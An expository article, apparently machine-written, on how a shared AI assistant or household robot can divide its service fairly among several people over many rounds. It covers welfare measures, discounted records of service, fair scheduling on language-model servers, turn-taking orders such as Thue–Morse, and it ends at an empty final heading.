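# Fairness over time when one AI assistant or robot repeatedly serves several people

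## One assistant, several people and many decisions

Fairness over time is a property of a whole series of decisions. Each decision can be defensible while the series is unfair, because the same person keeps losing. This matters when the same few people repeatedly depend on one decision-maker and most decisions please some of them and disappoint others. Families and committees have long faced this problem. It also arises when several people share one AI assistant, which may be a robot, a software agent or a program that recommends films. Economists and computer scientists have studied it under several names, including repeated fair division and perpetual voting.

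Three flatmates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, share one assistant. It runs the household robot, orders food, sets the heating and chooses the film on film nights. Ana and Ben like thrillers, while Chloe likes documentaries. Ana and Ben both want the robot at six in the evening, Ana for the laundry and Ben for the cooking. Most early research on fitting a machine's behaviour to human wishes assumed one machine and one human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) instead studies a robot that acts for several people at once. It starts from the premise that people want different things, so no robot can match everyone's preferences perfectly. Somebody therefore has to decide how the robot should balance them.

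### The model

A round is one occasion on which the assistant must decide whom or what to favour. In each round it faces some options and picks one. Every person has a utility for every option, a number for how much that person gains from it by his or her own lights. Write u(i, t) for what person i gains in round t from the option that the assistant picks. The running total of person i after t rounds is then

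U(i, t) = u(i, 1) + u(i, 2) + … + u(i, t).

Suppose a film night is worth 1 point to people who like the film and 0 to the others. After two thrillers and one documentary, Ana and Ben have 2 points each and Chloe has 1. This arithmetic relies on two assumptions that aren't obviously true. Adding up the rounds treats a pleasant evening last March as equal to one tonight, and comparing the totals treats a point for Ana as equal to a point for Chloe.

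Decisions come in two types. An exclusive service, such as an hour of the robot's time, benefits one person, so u(i, t) is positive for whoever receives it and zero for everyone else. A shared decision, such as the room temperature or tonight's film, has one outcome for everyone, and any number of people may like it. Mathematically, an exclusive service is a special case of a shared decision, but the difference affects what people can complain about. Each person accumulates a share of the robot's hours, so Ben can envy Ana if he prefers her share to his own. When they watch the same films, neither has a separate share to envy, and the natural comparison is how often each person got their way.

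An unusual taste can also help or hurt the person who has it. Someone who wants the robot at three in the afternoon, when nobody else does, will nearly always get it. But when three people choose a film together and only one wants a documentary while the others want a thriller, she will nearly always lose, even if nobody wishes her harm.

The model must also specify what the assistant knows about the future. If the assistant knows the schedule, it can plan the whole series at once. More often it decides online, as requests arrive. *Perpetual Voting* (2021), a study of repeated group choices, defines an online decision as one made knowing past decisions but nothing about future ones. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) expresses the same idea as a function that takes every earlier round with its outcome, plus the current round's options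 and preferences, and returns one winner.

A robot that doesn't know who will ask for its time later can't always share that time equally. Suppose it has one free hour each evening. Ben and Chloe both ask for Monday's hour, and only one of them will ask for Tuesday's. To give each of them an hour, the robot should give Monday's to whoever won't ask on Tuesday. But on Monday it doesn't know who that will be, so either choice could leave one person with both hours and the other with none.

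### Four ways to rank the outcomes

To choose between two plans, the assistant needs a way to rank them using three people's totals. Fickinger and colleagues define the robot's goal as maximizing a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's utilities into one number. Their examples are the sum and the minimum. Two other measures, leximin and Nash welfare, recur in work on fair division.

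Suppose the household plans twelve film nights in advance. Chloe's documentaries can be separate films or a six-part series that the household would have to watch in full. Chloe would enjoy all six parts, and Ben would enjoy one.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Sum | Lowest total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve thrillers | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight thrillers, four documentaries | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 256 |
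| Six thrillers, six separate documentaries | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 |
| Six thrillers, the six-part series | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 | 6 | 252 |

The sum, or utilitarian criterion, adds up everyone's totals. It ranks twelve thrillers first, with 24 points, even though Chloe's total is zero.

Maximin ranks plans by the total of the worst-off person. Both plans with six thrillers tie for first here, since nobody's total falls below 6 in either. Maximin does not break the tie, although the series gives Ben an extra evening and leaves nobody worse off.

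Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the total of the worst-off person in each plan, then, if those are equal, the total of the second worst-off, and so on. From lowest to highest, the totals are 6, 6, 6 with separate documentaries and 6, 6, 7 with the series, so leximin selects the series.

Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the totals. Eight thrillers and four documentaries give the highest product, 256. With k thrillers among twelve separate films, the product is k × k × (12 − k), which is largest at k = 8. Thrillers are then two thirds of the films, matching Ana and Ben's share of the household. This result is consistent with "simple proportionality", a standard that *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) attributes to Martin Lackner, who introduced perpetual voting in 2020. The standard requires each option to win in proportion to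 the number of people who approve it when tastes never change and everybody approves exactly one option.

So the measures differ in how much weight they give to the number of people who share a preference. Suppose the flat has nine thriller fans and Chloe is still the only one who prefers documentaries. Maximin would still give her six nights out of twelve, because its result depends only on the lowest total, not on how many people have that total. Nash welfare would give her one. No formula can settle whether six is generous or absurd, because that depends on whether one thinks of fairness as something owed to each person or as a division of influence among them.

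They also respond differently to a change of units. Suppose Chloe reports that a good film night is worth 3 to her, while Ana and Ben stay at 1. An assistant that maximises the sum now shows a documentary every night, which scores 36 points against 24 for all thrillers. An assistant that follows maximin cuts her to three documentaries, because nine thrillers and three documentaries leave all three people at 9. The ranking by Nash welfare does not change, since tripling one person's numbers triples every product. This is an advantage where nobody can check whether Chloe's 3 means the same as Ana's 3. However, if every available plan leaves someone with nothing, all the products are zero and Nash welfare cannot rank the plans. It is also awkward to use for chores, where utilities are negative.

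### Why one round is too short

The same four measures can be applied to a single film night. A thriller gives Ana, Ben and Chloe 1, 1 and 0, and a documentary gives them 0, 0 and 1. The thriller has the higher sum. It also ranks higher under leximin, because the worst-off person gets 0 either way and the second worst-off does better with the thriller. Under maximin and Nash welfare, the films tie at zero. An assistant that judges each evening separately can therefore use the most egalitarian of the four measures and still show twelve thrillers in a row.

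Voting does not solve the problem either. In an example from *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, friends who go out together every week choose by simple majority and end up at the same pizza place each time. More generally, *Perpetual Voting* points out that under standard voting rules a majority may dictate every decision while some voters disagree with every outcome. People who keep losing may also stop taking part. Chloe, after enough thrillers, may stop saying what she would like to watch. According to *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, perpetual voting methods aim to keep everybody taking part by giving each voter a reasonable expectation of getting their way at some point.

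Applying the measure to the running totals helps. After two thrillers the totals are 2, 2 and 0. A third thriller would leave Chloe at 0 and a documentary would lift her to 1, so the documentary is now the better choice under maximin, leximin and Nash welfare, but the thriller still gives the higher sum. Adding up everyone's totals gives the same number as adding up the sums of all the rounds, so an assistant that maximises the sum doesn't need to remember earlier rounds, as long as tonight's choice does not change what is possible tomorrow. The assistant needs that memory only if it also takes the distribution into account.

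The trouble with a single round is even clearer with exclusive services. If Ana and Ben both want the only robot at six tonight, one of them must go without, whatever the rule. Over a week, one can have four evenings and the other three, and over a fortnight they can have seven each. Chores have the same structure. *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (2026) begins with housemates who must each do exactly one chore a day, some chores being harder than others. Somebody gets a hard chore every day, but the housemates have a legitimate complaint only if the same people get the hard ones day after day.

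In *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items*, Igarashi, Lackner and Nardi (2023) studied how far repetition can make up for unfairness when the same set of items, such as household chores, is allocated many times. They proved that if the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people, some sequence of allocations is both proportional and Pareto-optimal. Proportional means that each of n people gets at least one nth of the value they place on everything together. Pareto-optimal means that no other sequence would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

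Freedom from envy, where nobody values another person's share above their own, is harder to achieve. With two people and an even number of rounds, as in Ana and Ben's fortnight, an envy-free and Pareto-optimal sequence always exists. In general, for any fixed number of rounds, some cases have no such sequence, but every case has one if the household can choose the number of rounds to suit it. These results apply to a planner who knows that the same items will return, so an assistant that decides online cannot rely on them.

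### Shared assistants in late 2026

Products that fit this description are new. Google Labs, Google's unit for experimental products, opened its agent CC to groups on 17 September 2026, starting with families and households (Shane, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*, 2026). Up to six people can share one CC. According to Engadget's *Google's revamped CC is an AI agent for families and groups*, the agent has its own Google account, to which members forward the emails they choose, and it keeps a calendar and task list that all members can see. ETV Bharat's *Google Labs Launches CC, An AI Agent Built To Help Families* (2026) adds that CC can plan the week's meals and builds a shared memory of the household's preferences, such as favourite restaurants, while keeping personal details like dietary needs separate. The experiment is open only to adults in the United States.

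Neither account mentions a rule for what CC does when members want different things. Much of its work doesn't create this conflict, since filling in a school form for one parent takes little from the other. Choosing meals and restaurants can, however, and a list of favourite restaurants doesn't show who got to choose last time.

Other households have adapted an agent built for one person. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as a personal agent that works toward its user's goals and remembers what matters to that user. In *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager for my family* (Tom's Guide, October 2026), the journalist Amanda Caswell described handing it the administration of a household of five, including scheduling three children's matches and medical appointments. In such an arrangement, the other four people's share of the agent's attention presumably depends on how the account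 holder words her instructions.

One product did have a published rule for dividing use. Tech Edition (2025) reported that in ChatGPT's group chats, each reply counted toward the usage allowance of the person ChatGPT was answering. The rule did not determine whose question came first; OpenAI left ChatGPT to judge from the conversation when to reply and when to stay quiet. OpenAI has since retired the feature, and its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives 9 July 2026 as the end date for new group chats.

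Ana, Ben and Chloe could instead each have their own agent and let the agents work things out among themselves. Some products of late 2026 work this way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents fill one group cart. In the paper's simulations, groups did worse with one agent per person than with a single agent for everybody in all four settings tested, though better instructions sometimes closed the gap. This is a reason to prefer one shared assistant, and it makes how that assistant treats each person over the months more important.

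### What has to be settled

Chloe's twelve thrillers show that the assistant must remember something about past decisions, and somebody has to decide what. It could count how often each person got their way, add up utilities, or note only who had the most recent turn. It also needs a way to handle the week when Chloe was away and the requests she never made because she expected to lose.

The assistant might use the record to take turns between people, to keep each person's envy below some limit, or to multiply each person's preferences by a weight that rises when that person has done badly so far and falls when they have done well.

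Any such rule gives people a reason to influence the record. Fickinger and colleagues observe that with several people the situation is no longer fully cooperative, because the robot works for the group while each person works for themselves and may gain by misrepresenting what they want. If the assistant favours people who lost out in the past, Ben can benefit by appearing to have lost out. He may not need to lie if asking more often or complaining more loudly has the same effect.

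## What the assistant should remember, and for how long

If Ana and Ben both want the robot at six, the assistant can give it to whoever has had less so far. How it judges who has had less depends on its record of service, which is whatever it keeps about each person's past gains, wins or losses. The designer must decide what to record, when to judge whether the entries are fair, and how to treat people who join late or stay away.

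### What to enter

Suppose that last week Ana had the robot on four evenings for half an hour each, and Ben on two evenings for an hour and a half each. Ana is ahead in turns, four to two, but Ben is ahead in hours, three to two. Who is ahead in utility depends on what clean laundry and a cooked dinner were worth to them, which the assistant has to ask about or guess.

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) define a status function, which takes the whole history of decisions and returns one number per person for how well that person is doing. The number may be a count of items received, a sum of utilities or a measure of envy. The paper defines a history as unfair to anyone whose number is below the group's average, and unfair in favour of anyone above it. If three children have received 6, 8 and 10 doughnuts, the average is 8, so the history is unfair to the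 first child and unfair in favour of the third.

### When to check

Write s(t) for the list of everyone's status after t rounds, and T for the last round. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four tests by the moments at which they look at this list:

- Long-term fairness depends only on s(T), the position at the end.
- Periodic fairness depends on s(p), s(2p), s(3p) and so on, for a chosen interval p.
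- Anytime fairness is periodic fairness with p = 1, so it takes in the position after every round.
- Bounded fairness depends on the position whenever some condition holds, for instance each time another dozen doughnuts has gone. The condition could also be an event without a timetable, such as a flatmate moving out.

In their running example, somebody hands out 24 doughnuts one at a time to three children, who eat them immediately. If Ana, Ben and Chloe take the children's place, and a check succeeds only when all three have had the same number of doughnuts, three ways of handing them out give different results.

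| Order | At the end | After each dozen | After every three | After every doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight to Ana, eight to Ben, eight to Chloe | Passes | Fails at 8, 4, 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Four to each in turn, then four to each again | Passes | Passes | Fails at 3, 0, 0 | Fails |
| One to each in turn, eight times | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails at 1, 0, 0 |

No order passes the strictest test, which requires equal shares at every moment, because somebody has to get the first doughnut. An anytime test for things that cannot be split therefore needs some tolerance, such as letting a person be at most one doughnut ahead of anyone else. Handing out one each in turn passes that version.

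The intermediate checks matter when it is better to receive something early. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for the next two. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for all four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan. But two months into the first plan, country A has received 40,000 doses and country B none, and people in country B may have fallen ill by then.

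The assistant also has to combine several checks into one verdict. It can average them or use the worst one. Both methods ignore who was behind at each check, so a week that was unfair to Ana and a week that was unfair to Ben look the same as two weeks that were unfair to Ana. To keep that information, Alamdari and colleagues measure how far each person is above or below the group's average after each round, then add up the results for each person. The sums show a small bias in the fairest order in the table. Ana always gets her doughnut first and Chloe always gets hers last, so over the 24 rounds Ana's sum is +8, Ben's is 0 and Chloe's is −8.

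### Full recall and discounted recall

The most obvious record is a running total that never forgets. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, call this perfect recall and propose an alternative in which old entries fade. After each round, the assistant multiplies a person's old balance by a number g between 0 and 1, then adds that person's new gain:

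Z(t) = g·Z(t−1) + u(t).

A gain from k rounds ago counts for g^k of its original value, so g = 1 gives the ordinary running total and g = 0 counts only the current round.

A discounted balance can never exceed a fixed limit. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

Z(t) = u(t) + g·u(t−1) + g²·u(t−2) + …

If no single gain is larger than u_max, the balance is at most u_max·(1 + g + g² + …) = u_max/(1−g). With gains of at most 1 and g = 0.99, the balance always stays below 100, whereas a running total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 rounds.

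Kumar and Yeoh illustrate the difference with a late joiner. Alice is the only user for ten rounds, and Bob arrives in the eleventh. Under full recall, the assistant favours Bob until he has caught up. They suggest this may be unfair to Alice, since she took nothing from him while he was absent. The size of the effect is easy to calculate if each round offers one hour of service, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the assistant follows maximin on the balances. For several values of g, the table gives the half-life, which is the number of rounds an entry takes to lose half its weight. It also gives the effective window, 1/(1−g), which is roughly how many recent rounds the record covers.

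| g | Half-life in rounds | Effective window | Hours Bob gets before Alice's next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 (full recall) | none | unlimited | 10 |

So discounting shortens Bob's run of priority, but only if the record fades quickly compared with the time that Alice was alone. It would shorten his run by the same amount if he had been there from the start and had asked for the robot every time, and Alice had got it on all ten occasions. The balances would be the same, so with g = 0.9 he would again get five hours before her next one, though he would have a much better claim to all ten. The record contains only what people received, so to tell the two cases apart, the assistant would also have to note who was present and asking.

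The half-life also depends on how often a decision comes up. With g = 0.99, an entry for the robot's daily free hour loses half its weight in about ten weeks, while an entry for a weekly film night takes sixteen months. A household that wants both records to fade over a season needs a different g for each.

Kumar and Yeoh's main argument for forgetting is practical. Many assistants learn a policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, rather than following a written rule. To act on history, such a program needs the record as part of its input, and a running total keeps reaching values that the program has not encountered before. Alamdari and colleagues had already proved that a finite memory cannot reproduce every status function exactly, and a total that grows without limit is one of the functions it cannot reproduce. Averages do not solve the problem,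 because updating one requires a count of the rounds so far, which also grows. By the thousandth round, a new gain also moves the average only a thousandth of the way toward that gain.

In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, a program divided two items per round among ten simulated people. Eight of them valued an item randomly between 0 and 1, and the other two always valued it between 0.8 and 1, so a program that maximized only total utility would keep serving those two. Nine tenths of the reward depended on the change in a fairness measure, either the lowest balance or Nash welfare, and the rest on the utility handed out. Each program trained for a million rounds, divided into episodes of 100 to 10,000 rounds, and the researchers ran every configuration ten times. They judged the results by each person's true, undiscounted total over an episode.

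The program without memory produced high inequality throughout. Full recall worked well in episodes of up to 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it was no fairer than having no memory. The discounted versions, which gradually forgot the past, continued to learn at every length and produced more equal lifetime totals than full recall. With Nash welfare, g = 0.9 was enough. Raising the lowest balance needed a longer memory, because the reward changes only when the worst-off person's position does. For that goal, g = 0.99 worked.

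That result concerns learning with limited training. A million rounds of training amount to only a hundred episodes of 10,000 rounds each, and Kumar and Yeoh note that some of the weaker methods seemed to be catching up near the end. The experiments also left out a compromise that Alamdari and colleagues had tried on smaller problems, which was to store only how far each person is ahead of the lowest total. These differences are enough to apply maximin, and they stay small as long as the assistant keeps people's totals close together. A program that follows a written rule for three flatmates hardly faces this difficulty, because it can easily keep three running totals for decades. Whether it should forget the past therefore depends more on fairness than on computing limits.

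### Whole lives or each moment

With g = 1, only people's totals matter, and with g = 0, only the current difference between people matters. Philosophers debate the same two positions, but about stages of a human life instead of rounds. *Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017) traces the dispute to a 1989 article by Dennis McKerlie. Most egalitarians had assumed that equality concerns whole lives. McKerlie objected that this view allows any inequality, however severe, as long as it cancels out by the end. He suggested that egalitarians look instead at inequality between people who are alive at the same time.

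Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, describes a case that challenges the whole-life view. God has two equally deserving servants, Job1 and Job2. For forty years Job1 has every blessing and Job2 lives in misery, and for the next forty years they change places. Their lives are equally good overall, but Temkin denies that the exchange answers the complaint about the first forty years. He says the same of a caste system in which everyone spends time in every caste.

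A case from Galanis and Veneziani is also hard for the opposing view. It divides lives into four stages and gives each stage a number for welfare. The last column below adds to their figures the gap in running totals, which an assistant with full recall would see.

| | One person | The other | Gap within each stage | Gap in running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They change places | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 10, 0 |
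| They never change places | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |

On the each-moment view, which compares people stage by stage and adds up the gaps, the two cases are equally bad. That is hard to accept, because in one of them the same person always loses. Also on this view, two people with identical lives, in which welfare rises from 1 to 4, are unequal if one was born a stage later.

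Temkin concludes that each view is plausible in some cases and implausible in others. He also discusses comparing corresponding stages, such as one person's youth with another's. Galanis and Veneziani prefer this as a target because it gives everyone the same pattern of welfare, not just the same total. But this target is awkward when someone joins late. To give Bob the same first ten rounds as Alice had, the assistant would have to serve only him for ten rounds while Alice waited.

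*Equality, Priority, and Time* (Kappel, 1997) offers a different explanation based on the priority view, which holds that a benefit has greater moral value the worse off its recipient is. On this view, Job2's first forty years are bad because he is suffering and help would do him so much good, regardless of how comfortable Job1 is. This explains why the case of the two Jobs is so much more disturbing than a household that watches twelve thrillers followed by twelve documentaries. Consent also matters. If Ana wants the robot most during her exams and Ben wants it most in the summer, they can agree to exchange long stretches, and neither has a complaint.

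The dispute affects whether an assistant may compensate anyone at all. On a strict each-moment view, giving Ben ten evenings in a row because Ana had the previous ten only adds a second inequality to the first. Every rule that favours people who lost before, for example by giving their preferences more weight, assumes that later gains can offset earlier losses. That assumption is reasonable for films and robot hours, which are small and similar from week to week. Periodic checks on the running totals then address much of what troubled McKerlie. As the table shows, they reveal a large gap halfway through the exchange and a growing gap when no exchange ever comes.

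Totals alone do not account for urgent need. If Chloe breaks her leg in a month when her total is the highest, a rule based only on totals puts her last in line for the robot just when she cannot carry her own shopping. The priority view supports helping her now, and an assistant can do so only if it considers her present situation as well as the record.

### A record kept by a language-model server

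Large computer systems already use such records to divide service. A server that runs a language model, for example, receives requests from many clients at once. Many servers take requests in order of arrival, so a client who sends hundreds of them slows down everyone else. Providers often limit each client's requests per minute, but then part of the machine can sit idle while a client who has reached the limit waits.

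Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, designed a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter to avoid both problems. It adapts fair queueing, a method that communication networks use to share a link. What it enters is the amount of work and not the number of requests, because a client whose requests are 2,000 tokens long uses far more of the machine than one whose requests are 200 tokens long. In their experiments each token that the model reads counts as 1 and each token that it writes counts as 2, since writing is slower. The scheduler works as follows:

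1. Every client starts with a counter at zero.
2. A new request joins the queue. If its sender has no other request waiting, the scheduler compares the sender's counter with the lowest counter among the clients who are waiting, and raises it to that level if it is below. If nobody is waiting, the comparison is with the client who left the queue last.
3. When the machine has room, the scheduler picks the client with the lowest counter and starts that client's oldest request. It adds the tokens to be read to the counter at once, then picks again, until the next request no longer fits in memory.
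4. As the model writes, the scheduler adds 2 to a client's counter for every token written for that client. It doesn't need to know in advance how long an answer will be.

Step 2 prevents an idle client from saving up credit. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe use such a server. Ana and Ben are waiting, with counters at 900 and 1,000, when Chloe returns from a month away with hers at 200. Step 2 raises Chloe's counter to 900, level with Ana's. Without this adjustment, the server would put her requests first until she had used another 700 units. The adjustment never lowers a counter, so an absence doesn't cancel a debt. If Chloe had used a lot before leaving and came back at 1,500, she would stay at 1,500 and wait for the others to catch up.

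Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how unequal the service can become. Let B be the larger of two amounts, the service counted for reading the longest allowed request and the service counted for writing as many tokens as fit in memory at once. At any moment, the counters of the waiting clients differ by at most B. If two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, step 2 never applies to them, so each client's service equals the rise in that client's counter. Their counters differ by at most B at both the start and the end, so the amounts of service they receive differ by at most 2B, however long the period lasts. With the 10,000-token memory of the main experiments, B is 20,000 units and the limit is 40,000. Sheng and colleagues also showed that no scheduler that fills the available memory and never interrupts a request can guarantee a gap below about half this limit.

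To test step 2, they compared the scheduler with a version that lacked it. For five minutes, one client sent requests only in alternate minutes and used less than its share, while another kept the server overloaded. Then both sent 60 requests a minute, more than the server could handle. The full scheduler served them equally. The version without step 2 served the first client far more, because its counter was still low from the first five minutes.

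They also replayed ten minutes of real traffic from a public chatbot site, treated as coming from 27 clients. They measured inequality by adding up how far each client's service fell short of the best-served client's, leaving out shortfalls that arose because a client asked for little. This total averaged 434 when the server took requests in order of arrival, 324 with counters but no adjustment, and 252 with the full scheduler. A limit of five requests a minute reduced it to 84, but the server then processed 340 tokens a second, compared with 779 under the full scheduler.

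The rule against saved credit suits a machine whose idle time is lost anyway. The server could not save the time Chloe left unused while she was away, and compensating her would delay Ana and Ben when she returned. The rule is less suitable if people stay away because of how the assistant treats them. If Chloe stops asking for the robot after losing every evening for a month, she counts as idle, and the rule raises her count to the level of the others as soon as she asks again. The people with the strongest complaints may therefore lose their claim to priority by giving up. A household assistant could apply the rule when somebody is on holiday and leave the balance alone when they are at home but have stopped asking, although it would have to find out which is the case.

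### When one request becomes a long task

The token counter was designed for separate requests. An AI agent that fixes a program or researches a question may call the model hundreds of times, and each call has to wait for the previous one. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, argue that token counts don't include the delays that accumulate across these calls. The computation needed for each token also varies with how much text the model has to take into account and what else the machine is processing. The systems they tested included llm-d, serving software used in data centres, with an admission policy based on the token counter. At high load, the server rotated between agents to keep their token counts level. This made it discard stored work on their earlier text and redo it, which slowed all the agents down.

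Lee and colleagues tested the opposite policy with 100 sessions of coding agents, having the server keep an agent's stored work while the agent was busy elsewhere. The typical agent benefited, but agents that had not yet started could wait a very long time for space. Relative to a fair share, the median delay fell from 1.4 to 1.0, while the delay that only one agent in a hundred exceeded rose from 6.6 to 10.7.

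Their own system, Duru, therefore records delay instead of tokens. It scores each task by dividing the service the task should have received under equal sharing by the work the server has completed for it. A score of 1 means that a task received its fair share, and a higher score means that it fell behind. For example, a task that needs 10 minutes on an otherwise empty machine should finish in 30 minutes if three tasks share the machine equally. If it takes 45, its score is 1.5. Time an agent spends using other tools does not count, so a pause earns no credit here either.

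The server gives priority to the tasks with the highest scores. A new task has no completed work to divide by, so Duru divides by an estimate of its next few steps, and the score rises quickly if the task has to wait. If memory is full and a waiting task's score has reached 1, Duru admits it and pauses other tasks to make room. Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, this lowered the 99th-percentile score, which only one task in a hundred exceeded, by an average of 44.4 per cent. The server still processed between 91.8 and 127.4 per cent as much as it did under the comparison system. The 99th-percentile score got worse in one combination, mainly because reading long texts delayed the writing of answers.

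Measuring delay brings the record closer to what people sharing an assistant notice, since a half-hour wait is worse for someone with a five-minute errand than for someone with a three-hour job. But Lee and colleagues define equal shares between tasks, whereas the token counter is based on equal shares between clients. Under their definition, a person gains nothing by splitting one task among several helper agents, because the helpers divide a single share, but does gain by starting separate tasks. If Ben runs three research jobs while Ana and Chloe each run one, he is entitled to three fifths of the machine.

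## Taking turns

The shortest useful record of service is the name of whoever goes next. That is enough for strict rotation, in which the assistant serves everyone in a fixed order and then repeats it. Ana, Ben and Chloe take turns in the order ABC, ABC and so on, so nobody is ever more than one turn ahead.

Equal turns give people equal total benefit if everyone wants the service whenever their turn comes and every turn is worth the same. The second condition fails if everyone prefers Saturdays. If a robot works seven evenings a week, three people still get equal shares of Saturdays over time, because each week contains two full cycles plus one turn, which moves Saturday to the next person. If the robot is off on Sundays, a week contains exactly two cycles and the same person gets every Saturday. In general, rotation shares out every position in a repeating pattern equally only if the length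 of the pattern and the number of people have no common factor above 1.

### Orders for slots of unequal value

Suppose Ana and Ben share the robot for four evenings, and its help is worth 4 on the first evening, then 3, 2 and 1. Plain alternation (ABAB) gives Ana 4 + 2 = 6 and Ben 3 + 1 = 4, because Ana has the better evening in both pairs. Reversing the second pair (ABBA) gives each of them 5.

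There are two natural ways to extend ABBA. Repeating it gives a snake order. The Thue–Morse order instead appends a copy of everything so far with A and B exchanged, so A becomes AB, then ABBA, then ABBABAAB. The table compares the two orders over eight evenings, first with values that fall in equal steps and then with values that fall steeply at the start.

| Order | Values 8, 7, 6, … 1: Ana, Ben | Values 64, 49, 36, … 1: Ana, Ben |
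|---|---|---|
| Plain alternation, ABABABAB | 20, 16 | 120, 84 |
| Snake, ABBAABBA | 18, 18 | 106, 98 |
| Thue–Morse, ABBABAAB | 18, 18 | 102, 102 |

Khovanova and Madhavarapu (2026) explain in *Fair Duels after a False Start* why the longer Thue–Morse blocks do better. A block of two gives both people the same number of turns. A block of four also equalises the average time of their turns, and a block of eight equalises their spread around that average. Each doubling makes the two people's sums equal for one more power of the turn numbers, so four turns are enough when the value of a turn falls in a straight line, eight when it follows a quadratic curve and sixteen when it follows a cubic one.

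In *Greedy Galois Games* (2011), Cooper and Dutle imagine a duel in which both players have the same small chance of hitting, and the next shot always goes to whoever is less likely to have won so far. Each shot is worth slightly less than the one before, because the duel may already be over. As the chance of a hit shrinks toward zero, the order of shots approaches the Thue–Morse order. An assistant follows the same rule if each slot is worth slightly less than the one before and goes to whoever has received less total value so far.

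The rule also corrects for mistakes. Khovanova and Madhavarapu consider a case in which Ana accidentally takes the first two turns. Ben gets the next two to even the count, then goes first in each of the next four pairs to make up for having waited. Ever finer corrections follow, and after 796 turns the order settles into a repeating block of 16 turns. The undisturbed Thue–Morse order never settles into a repeating block, but a household would hardly notice the difference.

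No order of turns helps if one slot is worth more than all the others together. *How to make the most of a shared meal* (2011) gives the example of an estate in which a mansion is worth more than everything else combined. Whoever chooses first stays ahead, even if the other person gets all the rest.

In *Who Picks First?*, Chernulich and Yenmez (2026) prefer the snake to the Thue–Morse order for people who take turns choosing items. They compare the two people's best items, then their second-best items, and so on, and require the person with the better item to change at every step. The Thue–Morse order above fails this requirement because Ben has the better item at both the second and third steps. The snake also needs no running tally, and people can predict their next turn from their last one. Tennis players serve in snake order in tiebreaks. Football's rule-makers tried it for penalty shoot-outs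 in 2017 and dropped it in 2018.

Chernulich and Yenmez also consider items that do not divide evenly, as when three people share seven evenings, so one person must get three and the others two each. If Chloe gets the extra evening, their rule lets Ana and Ben choose before her in every round, with Ana and Ben swapping order each time: ABC, BAC, C. If all three rank the evenings the same way, Ana gets the best and fifth-best, Ben the second and fourth, and Chloe the third, sixth and seventh. Neither Ana nor Ben then envies Chloe if any one of her evenings is left out.

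This can overcompensate. If the evenings are worth from 7 points down to 1, Ana and Ben get 10 points each and Chloe gets 8, despite her extra evening. Chernulich and Yenmez accept this because nobody was entitled to the extra item and their guarantee holds whatever the items are worth. A household that does this every week can fix the imbalance more easily by also rotating who gets the extra evening.

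### Patience

In a series without a fixed end, later turns may be worth less because people have to wait for them. Suppose each person values a turn at d times the value of the turn before it, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Strict rotation among three people is nearly fair if they are patient. With d = 0.99, the first gets 33.7 per cent of the total value, the second 33.3 and the third 33.0. Rotation becomes very unfair if they are impatient. With d = 0.5, the shares are 57, 29 and 14 per cent.

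Brandl and Mackenzie (2025), in *Patience Ensures Fairness*, asked when taking turns can be exactly fair without dividing a slot, paying anyone or drawing lots. Their model has infinitely many slots, which people may value differently. They proved that n people can always divide the slots proportionally, so that each gets at least one nth of the total value as they measure it, if at every point each person values all later slots together at least 2n − 3 times as much as the current one. If each slot is worth a constant fraction d of the one before, d must be at least 0.5 for two people and 0.75 for three. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because if d is below 2/3 for all three people, each values the first slot at more than a third of the total, and only one of them can have it.

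The proof builds the schedules one at a time. The people who do not yet have a schedule go through the slots in order, checking who would value the new schedule at more than one nth of the total if the next slot were added. If nobody would, the group adds the slot. If exactly one person would, the group adds the slot and that person takes the schedule. If several would, the group skips the slot. If no slot ever pushes the value above one nth for exactly one person, whoever values the schedule most takes it. The people still without a schedule value the one just taken at no more than one nth of the total, so enough remains for them. In its early stages, the procedure also holds back some slots so that what remains can still be divided finely. The last person takes all the leftover slots.

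Brandl and Mackenzie also proved that the slots can be divided without envy if nobody prefers a later slot to an earlier one and everyone is patient enough. But with more than a few people, their proof requires an extremely high level of patience. Even the proportional schedules have a practical drawback compared with strict rotation, because constructing them requires people to say how they value slots far into the future.

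### Perfect alternation

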